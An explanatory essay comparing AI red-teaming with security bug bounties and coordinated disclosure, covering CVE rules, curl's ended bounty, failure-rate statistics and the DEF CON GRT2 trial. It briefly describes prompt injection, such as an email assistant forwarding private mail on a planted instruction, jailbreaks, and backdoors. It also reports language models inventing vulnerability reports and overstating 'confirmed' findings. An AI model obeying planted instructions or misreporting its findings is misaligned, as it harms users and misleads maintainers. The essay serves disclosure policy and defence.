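# AI Red-Teaming and Security Bug Bounties: How Far the Comparison Holds

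## What are bug bounties, coordinated disclosure and AI red-teaming?

A bug bounty is a programme in which a company pays outsiders who report security weaknesses in its software. It is usually part of a wider practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which whoever finds a weakness tells the software's maker privately and waits to publish until the maker has had time to repair it. AI red-teaming is adversarial testing of an AI system, in which people or automated tools try to bring out harmful, false or otherwise unwanted behaviour. Bounties and red-teaming have different histories, but companies such as Google and Microsoft now use both on their AI products, and some researchers want AI testers' findings to be reported and handled in the same way as software bugs. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point to about thirty years of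 disclosure practice in security and propose a version of it for machine learning.

That practice developed around one kind of defect, the vulnerability. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the rulebook for the main international catalogue of vulnerabilities, define it in two parts. The first part covers "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product that can be exploited", with damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability, which means that somebody can read or alter what they should not, or put the system out of action. The second part covers any conditions or behaviour that let someone break a security policy, whether or not that policy is written down.

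### One vulnerability, from discovery to patch

Suppose a small firm sells an invoicing program that customers install on their own servers. The steps in this example follow two official descriptions of coordinated disclosure. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) with US and foreign partner agencies. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* comes from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

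A researcher types a stray quotation mark into the program's search box and gets a database error. She suspects SQL injection, a weakness that lets part of a user's text run as a database command. She tries a specially written search, and the program lists invoices that her account isn't allowed to open. She stops there. CISA advises vendors to let researchers exploit a weakness only as far as needed to confirm that it exists, and to forbid actions such as copying or deleting data, introducing malware and knocking the service offline.

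To find out where to send her report, she can check the vendor's website for security.txt, a standard-format file that many sites use to list contact details and link to the vendor's policy. Her report contains a summary, a proof of concept (the shortest input that reproduces the fault) and an estimate of the damage an attacker could do. In CERT/CC's vocabulary, she is both finder and reporter, the firm is the vendor, and the customers who must install the fix are deployers. She reports privately because announcing a fault before there is a fix can give attackers the advantage until one is available.

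The firm should acknowledge the report quickly; CISA suggests two to three business days. In triage, an analyst repeats the search, sees the same invoices, checks that the firm's policy covers this product, and ranks the report against the others in the queue. When judging the risk, the analyst should not assume that customers have followed the firm's advice on hardening their servers. The programmers then rewrite the search so that the database treats whatever a user types as plain text. It is good practice to send the researcher the patch to test and to check the rest of the product for the same mistake.

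During this time, both sides keep the weakness secret. The length of this embargo depends on the vendor's policy and on negotiation, and CISA warns that a long one does not necessarily reduce risk. An attacker may find the weakness independently, and each additional party who knows about it could leak it. When the patch is ready, the vendor publishes an advisory that anyone can read without logging in. It lists the affected versions, the cause, the severity and the remedy, and credits the researcher if she agrees. A vendor could instead include the fix in a routine update without announcing it, but far fewer customers install a fix when nobody has told them what it is for. Each customer's server remains vulnerable until that customer installs the patch.

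If the firm had never answered, the researcher could have gone to a coordinator, an organisation such as CERT/CC or CISA that mediates between reporters and vendors. The goal of CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* is for the agency, vendor and reporter to disclose the vulnerability at the same time.

Three shared systems make the advisory useful to people who have never heard of the firm. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which dates from 1999, identifies each vulnerability by a year and a number. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) names types of weakness, such as SQL injection. For example, CVE-2004-2761 and CVE-2020-5229 are separate vulnerabilities, but both are instances of CWE-328, which covers weak cryptographic hashes. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) expresses severity as a number. A customer who reads the advisory can use the CVE identifier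 to check whether they have the firm's program, the CVSS score to decide how urgently to act, and the CWE entry to learn what kind of mistake the programmers made.

The vendor itself often assigns the CVE identifier, since many vendors are CVE Numbering Authorities, organisations permitted to do so. The vendor has the right of first refusal, but if a vulnerability is already public and the vendor declines to assign an identifier or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising organisation decides whether the vulnerability exists. If it does, that organisation directs someone else to assign the identifier. After an authority publicly discloses an identifier it has assigned, it should publish the full record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. Under the CVE Program's rules, faults that programmers can fix independently should have separate identifiers, while products that share the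 same faulty code share one identifier.

All of this applies to AI software too. The same rules forbid an authority to decide based on the type of technology alone, and they list artificial intelligence as one example. Cattell and colleagues cite CVE-2023-29374, which let an attacker run code on a machine through a language model. The rules concern effects on security, which are obvious in a case like this but absent when a chatbot insults its user.

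### Disclosure programmes with and without payment

The firm in the invoicing story needed a vulnerability disclosure programme (VDP), a standing channel for reports with published rules about what researchers may test and what they can expect in return. The rules usually include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows the policy. A bug bounty adds a price list, and the vendor pays for each valid report within a published scope, meaning the systems and kinds of failure it accepts reports about.

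Governments treat coordinated disclosure and bug bounties differently. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* requires US federal civilian agencies to publish a disclosure policy but lets them decide whether to offer bounties. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act likewise requires software suppliers to have disclosure policies. In CISA's guide, bounties appear only near the end, as an incentive vendors might consider once the rest is in place.

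A bounty can also be narrower than a disclosure programme. Some bounties are open to everyone, and others only to researchers the company selects. Some require a non-disclosure agreement, so the researcher is paid but the public never hears of the weakness. CISA tells vendors to check for such terms before handing their programme to an outside bounty company, because the terms defeat the purpose of coordinated disclosure. So a company may pay for bugs or practise coordinated disclosure without doing both.

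Cattell and colleagues point out that the vendor writes a separate scope document for each bounty, whereas a CVE identifier depends on a general definition of vulnerability and on the norms of the security community. A real weakness that falls outside a bounty's scope can therefore receive a CVE identifier but no payment.

### What a red team does in security

The "red" in red-teaming comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian troops and red for the enemy. In the Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the US National Security Agency brought the idea to computing by having teams probe classified systems as an attacker would. A catalogue of security controls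 from the US standards institute NIST, quoted in the paper, describes exercises that "simulate attempts by adversaries to compromise organizational information systems".

An organisation hires a red team to learn whether a determined attacker could reach a target such as the payroll database, and whether its own staff would notice. The team may scan the network, send deceptive e-mails to employees or try to enter the building. Much of this is off limits to the researcher with the invoicing bug. For example, CISA lists social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving access, among the activities that a disclosure policy may prohibit.

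Red teams and bounty hunters are also paid differently. A client pays a red team for the engagement, and even a failed attack is useful because it provides information about the defences. A bounty hunter who finds nothing after a week's work earns nothing. A bounty is an open call through which people the company may never have met report single defects, while a red team works under contract and reports on how well one organisation held up, normally only to the client. Security professionals therefore had two distinct institutions long before anyone applied either term to a chatbot, and a company with one still had reason to want the other.

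### How AI developers borrowed the term

In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a "Generative AI Red Team" competition at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Thousands of people signed up to test eight large language models from various companies. Participants typed messages to the models to complete challenges, such as getting a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a mathematics problem or reveal a fake credit card number. Much of the competition involved jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past the safeguards meant to stop it from giving harmful answers.

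CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, responded with an article on what AI red-teaming means. In security, a red-teamer breaks into something. Someone who prompts a chatbot into behaving badly might not be hacking in that sense, and some experts cited in the article thought this was closer to stress-testing software. CSET itself worried that people who equate red-teaming with prompting overlook AI systems that do not take prompts, and favour safety (preventing harm from misuse or malfunction) over security (defence against attackers), even though attackers can steal a model or tamper with its training data.

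The term "red-teaming" already covered much more than crowds typing prompts into a model. OpenAI had announced that expert "red teams" tested GPT-4, and such experts may test whether a model will give dangerous help, for instance with a weapon. Google's list of red-team attacks, as CSET describes it, includes copying a model and planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how the model behaves. NVIDIA added tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through a failure. Majumdar and colleagues would extend the term furthest, to red teams at seven stages of a system's life, from inception to retirement. At inception, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all.

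After DEF CON 2024, CSET (2024) reported that "AI red-teaming" had widely become shorthand for testing with adversarial prompts, and that people in the field implicitly treated attacks on the model and its surrounding software as separate. Attendees with a security background still tended to understand the term in its older sense. A company's statement that it has red-teamed a model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who did the testing and what they were allowed to attack.

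### Flaws, vulnerabilities and incidents

Much of what AI red-teamers find would not count as a vulnerability, because nobody's data leaks and no system goes down. A wider term is needed, and "flaw" has become the usual choice. This is slightly unfortunate, because plenty of people still use "flaw" and "vulnerability" interchangeably, and the CVE Program defined a vulnerability as a kind of flaw in software or hardware in an older glossary, last updated in March 2021.

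For Cattell and colleagues, a flaw is any behaviour that people did not expect from a model and that falls outside the "defined intent and scope" of its design. Intent is the model's stated purpose. Scope is the set of limits within which the model should operate, including its known weaknesses, so the term has a slightly different meaning here than in a bounty. Both should appear in the model card, a document that developers publish alongside a model. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a common form for reporting AI problems, defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that "allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. This wording is nearly the same as the second half of the CVE definition, but it is not limited to security policy.

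The same behaviour can be a flaw under one definition but not the other. In prompt injection, someone plants text in material that an AI system reads, and the system obeys it as an instruction. A sample scope statement in Cattell and colleagues' paper says that a language model has no protections and that prompt injections are out of scope. Under their definition, a successful injection against that model is not a flaw, because the developer has disclaimed it. It could still be a flaw under Longpre and colleagues' definition, since violating an implicit policy is enough and nothing in the wording makes the developer's documentation decisive. Similarly, suppose an image generator's card promises to show people in various professions at the demographic rates of the United States. If the generator draws nearly all doctors as men, it has a flaw under Cattell and colleagues' definition because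 it breaks that promise. Without the promise, the case for a flaw under their definition is weaker, but a reporter using Longpre and colleagues' definition can still appeal to an unwritten rule against discrimination.

A written standard gives an adjudicator a text to judge reports against, but the vendor writes it, so a vendor with a sparse model card can be held to very little. Cattell and colleagues would therefore require a complete card and extend it to any use of the model that becomes common, whether or not the developer planned for it. An unwritten policy is harder for a vendor to evade, but its meaning is easier to dispute. Longpre and colleagues concede that deciding what is reportable involves "normative choices about acceptable AI behavior". Together, the definitions cover any behaviour of an AI system that departs from its stated purpose or violates a safety, security or similar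 policy, with or without an attacker. Cattell and colleagues add that people expect models to make mistakes, so one bad output may not be enough to count as a flaw.

An incident is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. For example, an e-mail assistant might forward a user's private messages whenever an incoming message contains an instruction to do so. That behavior is a flaw, and also a vulnerability, from the day the product ships. An incident occurs when a stranger sends such a message and receives the user's correspondence. A flaw can also lead to an incident without an attacker, as when a recruitment model ranks women below equally qualified men and a woman is rejected because of that ranking.

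### The activity and the institution

People who compare AI red-teaming with bug bounties often conflate two comparisons. One is about the activity of searching for failures, and whether coaxing a chatbot into misbehaving is like breaking into a server. The other is about the institution that receives reports, judges them, perhaps pays for them, and publishes them. The activity and the institution can each exist without the other. Longpre and colleagues observe that many jailbreaks appear on social media. In those cases, someone has searched for a failure but no institution has received the result. Conversely, an inbox for complaints about a chatbot is a simple institution, but most people who write to it were not searching for failures.

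The distinction matters because people use arguments about one comparison against the other. CSET may be right that prompting is not hacking, but that doesn't settle whether a company should have a private channel for reports about bad answers, with a deadline for replying. Similarly, any security team would recognise the theft of a model's files, but the procedure for handling that theft may not suit a report of bias. Some red-teaming has no place in a bounty under any rules. For example, if Majumdar and colleagues' team concluded at the inception stage that a product should not exist, there would be no product to file a report about.

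Generative Red Team 2, held at DEF CON in 2024, combined AI red-teaming with something like the first half of a disclosure programme. The previous year's event had been mostly a contest in clever prompting, but this time the crowd tested a single model and had to file reports. According to CSET, a flaw meant behaviour that significantly violated the model card. Because a language model's output varies from one run to the next, participants had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce the bad result. A team of judges assessed the submissions by hand throughout the weekend.

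The invoicing bug was easy to handle at every stage, for reasons that may not apply to AI. A single search reproduced it, so nobody disputed the evidence. When a model answers differently each time, the parties must first agree on how much evidence is enough for a finding. The bug was plainly within the firm's scope, whereas AI companies have to decide which kinds of failure to accept reports about. A few lines of new code fixed it, and it is unclear what a bounty achieves when no such fix is available. The harm was a breach of confidentiality, and a method suited to harms of that sort might miss discrimination and false answers altogether. Only one vendor needed to know before the public did, but a jailbreak can work against the models of several rival companies, which makes it harder to decide when to disclose it and whom to tell. The researcher was also protected by the law, or at least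 by the firm's promise, and that protection may not extend to someone who tests an AI system for bias or dangerous advice.

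## How well do bug bounties work in security itself?

Research from before 2026 is mostly favourable to bug bounties. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) summarises earlier studies as showing that bounties bring in more vulnerability reports, often for less than a company would spend on its own security work. It also reports that 72% of Fortune 100 firms have a bounty. But in 2026, several well-known programmes closed, paused or changed their terms after AI tools made it easy to produce many reports.

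### Yield, cost and clear rules

The bug bounty for curl paid an average of about $1,150, or slightly more, per confirmed vulnerability. curl is a free, open-source program and software library for transferring data over the internet, and it runs in phones, cars and televisions. Its bounty opened in April 2019 on HackerOne, a company that hosts such programmes, and closed at the end of January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), counts 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards, which came from a separate fund, the Internet Bug Bounty.

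Besides paying rewards, curl's maintainers had to read every report. Before 2025, somewhat more than 15% of submissions were real vulnerabilities, so the team assessed about six reports for each one it confirmed. Any comparison with in-house work needs to count the hours this took. Stenberg suggests that hunters may have found the easy bugs in the first five years. If so, a new bounty's early results would be a poor guide to its later ones.

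The evidence on clear rules is weaker. Piao and colleagues credit Laszka and colleagues with the first systematic study of bounty policies, which stressed that transparent, readable rules matter to a programme's success. The study's sample dates from 2016 and comes only from HackerOne. The effect of the rules is hard to isolate, since a company that writes them carefully may also reply faster or pay more.

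Many companies have yet to write such rules. Piao and colleagues collected 168 disclosure policies from companies that sell AI products. Among the policies that covered conventional security without mentioning AI, about half listed what was in scope, and only 31% made any service commitment, such as how quickly the company would respond.

### What bounty hunters complain about

Slow replies, disputes over severity and a lack of feedback come up repeatedly in the research on hunters that Piao and colleagues review. Hunters also find many programmes' terms ambiguous. Academics who report vulnerabilities have met inconsistent procedures and sometimes hostility.

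Severity ratings cause arguments partly because they determine how much a researcher is paid. Under the fixed payments that GitHub (2026) introduced in July for its public programme, a medium-severity finding earns $2,000 and a high-severity one earns $5,000, so rating a finding high instead of medium adds $3,000. GitHub had previously offered a range at each level, but the ranges left researchers uncertain and made extra work for its staff.

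Hunters also do a lot of unpaid work. Even in curl's better years, about five in six submissions never led to a confirmed vulnerability. Some were careless, but a careful researcher can also spend days on strange behaviour that turns out to be harmless or already documented.

Vendors also complain about these disputes. Stenberg writes that many reporters try hard to present a finding as critical but rarely help to write the fix. Payment by severity encourages this because it rewards a higher rating, not a better patch.

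One dispute at curl continued for months after the team fixed the bug. A bug reporter had found that curl's certificate check could wrongly accept a web address beginning with a dot. The team fixed it in December 2025 but declined to assign a CVE identifier, because an attack would require a series of very unlikely conditions. In February 2026 the reporter appealed to MITRE, which rules on such appeals. According to Stenberg, the team had to explain its decision to MITRE three times before MITRE upheld it on 24 June.

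### How AI-written reports ended curl's bounty

The AI in this case was a tool for finding bugs in ordinary software, whereas AI red-teaming tests how an AI system itself behaves. Still, curl's experience is relevant because it shows what can happen to a bounty when reports become easy to produce.

Stenberg dates the start of the decline to the second half of 2024. In 2025, the share of submissions that identified real vulnerabilities fell below 5%. Many of the rest were what he calls "AI slop", reports of vulnerabilities that a language model had made up. Reports that looked more respectable had also become worse, and he suspected that AI had misled the people who submitted them. Disproving a false report could take a long time, and he describes a serious mental toll on the team. The project stopped paying for reports, hoping to remove the incentive to submit invented findings.

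Money can't fully explain curl's trouble. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that their report volumes had stayed mostly flat or fallen slightly over the previous year while curl's rose sharply. Stenberg suspects the prospect of payment explains much of the trouble, but he admits he doesn't know why curl suffered more than the others.

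When curl ended its bounty, it also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, and reports dropped substantially. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, was unsure whether this was because the payments had ended or because people hadn't yet found the new address. The project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying for reports, because GitHub's reporting system lacked features it needed.

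The reports then came back in greater numbers, but most of them described real problems. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) dates the change to the return to HackerOne in March. By May, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), he was counting more than one report a day, double the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate, with quality "way higher than ever before". Ending payment did not keep the volume down. It may have discouraged people from inventing findings, but AI tools were also getting better at finding real bugs, and we can't tell from curl alone how much each contributed.

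The maintainers were soon overloaded again, and they accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. As a CVE Numbering Authority, curl was still subject to the 72-hour rule, but the project was prepared to leave urgent cases to the organisation above it. Stenberg (2026) reports that no such case arose and that the pause was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, a quarter of the number the bounty had produced in almost seven years. The most serious could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. An Anthropic employee had found it with the company's OSS Scanner, which searches open-source software for security problems.

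The curl project still offers no bounty. Since 26 October, it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public and to use the private channel only for high and critical ones. More than 90% of submissions in recent years have fallen below high severity. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws, but he hopes outsiders will help assess and fix them. In November he wrote that invented reports had been "practically gone" since spring, although all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI to some extent.

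### The Internet Bug Bounty and GitHub

The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, stopped taking new submissions on 27 March 2026, soon after curl left. HackerOne runs the program with money from sponsors, and it paid for vulnerabilities in open-source software that much of the internet relies on. In its notice, HackerOne said that AI-assisted research is finding vulnerabilities faster and more widely, and pointed to the balance between discoveries and the capacity to fix them.

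Some accounts put more weight on the burden of sorting reports. Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, writes that HackerOne paused the fund because the volume of AI-assisted submissions was overwhelming triage. HackerOne's own notice is better evidence of its stated reason, though the two problems can easily occur together. The fund was still paused in late May. Blizine (2026) carried a report that a HackerOne spokesperson, asked whether AI-generated reports had played a part, did not answer directly and said the company was considering changes to the programme.

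The pause also affected projects that had not seen the same flood of reports, such as Node.js, whose report volume had not risen meaningfully by January in HackerOne's comparison. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that the project had offered rewards through the fund since 2016 and could not continue without it.

GitHub, which hosts software projects, kept its bounty but split it into two tiers. The new rates apply to reports submitted on or after 27 July 2026.

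| Severity | Public programme | Invite-only programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) reports that GitHub's public programme previously paid $20,000 to $30,000 or more for a critical finding, and calculates that public rates fell by at least half at every level. Researchers can qualify for the VIP tier with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. GitHub limits public submissions from people who have not yet built a good record on HackerOne, and allows newcomers up to four reports at first. The company says it wants fewer low-effort and AI-generated reports.

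GitHub still accepts reports from researchers with no record, but pays them a third of what an established researcher would receive for the same critical vulnerability. One such finding is enough to qualify them for the higher tier. Other companies have made smaller changes. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) keeps its Firefox bounty, which has run for more than two decades, but raises the standard for the quality and novelty of reports.

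### When paying per finding works

Reports that take little effort to write are a problem because they still take time to check. Suppose an analyst needs an hour to check each report. If 15% are valid, the company spends just under seven hours of checking for every real vulnerability. If the valid share falls to 5%, that time triples to twenty hours, even though the reward stays the same.

If a valid report earns $1,000, one with a 2% chance of being valid is worth $20 on average to the hunter who submits it. Few people would spend two days writing that report, but it may be worth two minutes with a chatbot. The effort of producing a report used to discourage people from sending in weak ones, without any work by the company. Paying per finding therefore works when checking a report takes much less effort than producing it. AI tools sharply reduced the effort of producing reports, but at curl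 a person still had to do most of the checking.

A bounty program can respond by making bad reports less profitable. curl removed its reward, and GitHub reduced rewards for newcomers and limited how many reports they could send. People have suggested that curl charge a small fee for each report, but Stenberg rejected the idea because international payments and refunds would create more work and a fee would deter some people with genuine findings.

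It can also reduce the work of checking, which is easiest when a machine can do the checking. curl has had much less trouble with proposed code changes than with vulnerability reports, since about 200 automated jobs test each change before a maintainer needs to look at it. A vulnerability report with a working proof of concept is easier to check for the same reason, and Stenberg says AI tools are now good at writing proofs of concept.

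Agarwal provides an example of why running the code matters. He used groups of AI agents to search for software defects, then had other agents try to refute the findings. The process rejected about 79% of roughly 171 candidates before anyone reported them to a maintainer. He calculated that figure alone and after the fact, but the rejection rate was 83% on a later set of 30 candidates, with a more settled procedure. In one case, ten AI reviewers unanimously endorsed a supposed flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Another agent then compiled the software, tested it and found that the flaw did not exist.

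Even when a test shows that a bug exists, the bug may not matter. In May 2026, curl received a report produced with Anthropic's Mythos model that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, Stenberg and his colleagues agreed that one was a vulnerability. Of the other four, three were behaviours that curl's documentation already covered, and one was a bug with no security consequence.

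The same problem appeared on a larger scale in November, when Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg found that 41 were real problems, but only five of those were vulnerabilities and the rest were ordinary bugs. The project had recently become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability, which lowers the number of vulnerabilities somewhat. The reports came with code to reproduce the faults, but people still had to spend time deciding whether each one affected security. Reports about an AI system's own behaviour will often depend on this sort of judgement from the start.

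Making reports easier to check would not have solved the problem curl had by late 2026, because real bugs also have to be fixed. When Stenberg wrote about the 45 reports, eleven of the bugs were still waiting to be fixed. A bounty pays for discovery, which makes sense when discovery is the scarce part of the work. The Internet Bug Bounty had been built on roughly that assumption, giving 80% of its rewards to new findings and 20% to repairs.

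## When does a bad AI output count as a finding?

A bug hunter who reports a weakness in curl has to show that it exists and that it affects security. A working proof of concept proves the weakness exists, so most of the argument is about whether it affects security. With AI, it is harder to establish that a weakness exists. The company may agree that its chatbot gave a dangerous or false answer, but reply that it never claimed the chatbot was perfect and that it expected about this many mistakes.

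### One exploit and one bad answer

Some software vulnerabilities also work only occasionally, so randomness alone doesn't explain why bad AI outputs are judged differently. To exploit a race condition, for example, an attacker has to make two operations happen in the wrong order, which may take thousands of attempts. One success still proves the vulnerability, because a program that checks passwords is supposed to keep strangers out every time. People don't expect an AI model to be right every time. Cattell and colleagues argue that vendors and users should therefore judge a model's mistakes collectively, in a fair sample, before treating them as a problem that needs attention.

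Their main example is a spam filter. Users expect some junk to get through. If a user reports one missed e-mail, the vendor can add it to the training data but can do little else. Even thousands of missed e-mails might not lead the vendor to change its code or procedures. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy way around the filter. Suppose someone discovers that any junk message gets through if it ends with a particular sentence. Spammers could then get past the filter whenever they liked, and routine retraining might not stop them.

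Cattell and colleagues make an exception for outputs that the developer considers unacceptable even once. They describe a spectrum from these "not-even-once" failures to problems that only show up across billions of data points. Most companies would presumably count showing one patient another patient's medical records as a "not-even-once" failure. However, Cattell and colleagues don't list such failures, and say that each failure needs its own evaluation. A developer could therefore wait until it has seen a report to decide what is unacceptable.

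A single bad output can be useful even when it falls outside this exception. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that red-teaming often serves as an "existence proof" that a failure is possible. It can also reveal a kind of failure that nobody had thought to test for. They object to using such results to claim that one model is safer than another, or that one attack works better, without first checking that the numbers measure the same thing.

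### What a few runs can show

Suppose a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in one run out of a thousand, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the failure rate per run. With *p* at 0.001, ten runs give about a 1% chance of seeing the failure, so someone who tries ten times will almost certainly conclude that the chatbot is fine. But a million runs would produce dangerous advice about 1,000 times.

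| Failure rate per run | Chance of at least one failure in 10 runs | Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 runs | Expected failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 500,000 |
| 1% | 9.6% | over 99.9% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 63% | 1,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 1.0% | 10 |

A bounty hunter has an incentive to keep trying. If she tries 1,000 independent prompts, each with a 0.1% chance of producing a bad answer, she has a 63% chance of getting at least one. If she sends the company only that conversation, its staff can't tell whether the prompt works every time or she got lucky after 999 refusals. Rerunning the prompt many times would usually show which.

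Researchers can make the same mistake in published comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study by Huang and colleagues that compared two jailbreaking methods against Meta's Llama 2 model. Huang and colleagues reported an 89% success rate for their method and 31% for a rival. For their own method, they generated 392 responses to each harmful request and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest. For the rival, they generated only one response at the end. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so much of the gap could come from the number of attempts.

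Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone could achieve by sending 160 supposedly harmful requests from another study to a small Llama 2 model without any jailbreak. They sampled 50 responses to each request, using a setting that makes the output more random, and at least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. That figure overstates the danger because some of the requests were harmless, including one about how subscriptions to adult websites work. It still shows why a success rate means little without the number of attempts and a definition of success.

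A clean test has limits too. If a company sees no failures in 3,000 independent runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. At a true rate of 0.1%, 3,000 runs would have roughly a 5% chance of producing no failures. The company could therefore see no failures in testing and still have about 1,000 in a million uses.

These calculations assume that every run has the same chance of failure, but some prompts fail more often than others. An average failure rate of 0.1% could mean that every prompt fails once in a thousand runs, or that one prompt in a thousand fails every time. A hunter who finds a prompt that fails every time can reproduce the failure at will, which gives the company something specific to investigate.

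In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues measured these differences by estimating each prompt's probability of producing a harmful output. Many prompts had a small probability, and much of the risk often came from the few with the highest probabilities. They used the pattern among the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the risk across a larger set of prompts. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their method assumes that later prompts resemble those in the test. They did not study attackers who adapt their prompts to the model, as bounty hunters do, so a company can't use thousands of harmless outputs from ordinary prompts to dismiss a harmful output from a hunter's unusual prompt.

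A company can screen out lucky hits by requiring the behaviour to recur in at least half of attempts, as OpenAI (2026) does for reports of prompt injection against its AI agents. The 0.1% failure would almost never pass. Near the threshold, the result depends heavily on the number of attempts. A prompt with a true success rate of 40% would pass a ten-run test about 37% of the time, but a hundred-run test only about 3% of the time. The company should fix the number of runs in advance and count only new ones, since the hunter chose the prompt because it had already worked.

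A 50% rule also excludes some failures that would do a lot of harm at scale. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction on a web page, and each AI agent that reads the page has a 1% chance of obeying it. If agents read the page 100,000 times, the attack will succeed about 1,000 times. The company may still prefer the rule because its staff can reproduce the reports that pass, but it shouldn't treat the rejected ones as harmless.

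Somebody also has to decide which outputs are bad, and mistakes at this step matter most when failures are rare. If an automated judge catches every dangerous answer but wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones, a chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.1% will appear to fail about 1.1% of the time, with about ten false alarms for every real failure. A judge's overall accuracy can hide such errors. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both fail half the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, their measured failure rates average 60% and 46%.

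### Why a flaw needs a written standard

Even an exact failure rate isn't enough to decide whether a system is flawed. Someone also has to state what the system is for and how well it should work. A translation tool that gets 2% of sentences wrong might be better than its makers hoped, while a tool that misses 2% of dangerous drug interactions might be unfit for use.

McGregor, Anoke and Judd (2024), in *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards*, argue that large language models could not be flawed under Cattell and colleagues' definition, because their model cards gave properties such as benchmark scores without stating intent or scope. They also argue that treating every bad prompt as a vulnerability would not solve the problem. A model that correctly refuses 99% of the prompts that would produce toxic text could still produce billions of toxic outputs. A company required to disclose vulnerabilities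 might then have to report billions of prompts separately, even if they all had the same cause. The CVE Program gives separate identifiers to faults that can be fixed independently, but this helps little when nobody knows which bad outputs share a cause.

Without a public standard, the vendor can also decide after receiving a report that it expected the behaviour. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found seven AI vendors whose policies exclude reports of "attacks" that result from expected model behaviour. This exclusion is reasonable if outsiders can look up what the vendor expected.

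Cattell and colleagues propose a system called coordinated flaw disclosure, which starts with a longer model card. The card's statement of intent would include measurable performance claims, and its scope would exclude known problems that the vendor can't or won't fix within the next year. In their sample card for a malware detector, the vendor claims a false negative rate of 0.1, meaning the detector misses one malicious file in ten. The claim applies to each customer's accumulated data if the customer has more than 100 devices.

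A customer can test a claim like that. If the detector misses 10 out of 100 malicious files, it is performing as the vendor said. If the claim is true, the detector would miss 20 or more only about 0.2% of the time, so 20 misses would be good evidence of a flaw, as long as the customer didn't select the files because the detector had missed them. The same paper also suggests a mission statement for an image generator that would be "free of demographic bias", which gives a reporter much less to measure against.

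Under the proposal, a reporter submits a set of inputs and outputs and explains how they violate the card. The vendor first checks that the examples support the report, then decides whether the behaviour violates the stated intent and is in scope. It can also reject the report on statistical grounds or ask for more data. The reporter can appeal a rejection to an independent panel.

The panel matters because an outsider sees only a small part of a system's behaviour. A vendor could truthfully say that a reporter's sample was biased, or say so to avoid admitting a real flaw. The panel could ask for the vendor's data and examine it in private if it was too sensitive to give to the reporter. Software would also rerun the reporter's examples. The vendor would keep the examples from accepted reports and test them again after updates, since a flaw that disappears in one version can return in the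 next.

### The Generative Red Team 2 trial

Generative Red Team 2, an event at DEF CON in August 2024, tried out this proposal. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 participants submitted 200 reports over two days and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. They tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a separate model that screened for harmful requests and responses. Staff from the Allen Institute and from UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, acted as the vendor and judged the reports.

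The organisers made the model card easy to attack by filling it with claims they knew the model could not meet, including support for all common uses of a language model, and by leaving out many details. According to AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, a report earned a bounty if it led the panel to change the model's documentation. Participants could appeal to the organisers.

AI Village's *Rubric* set out three questions for the judges:

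- **Significance:** does the report show a violation of the model card?
- **Consistency:** has a published evaluation already covered this behaviour, and if so, does the report agree with it?
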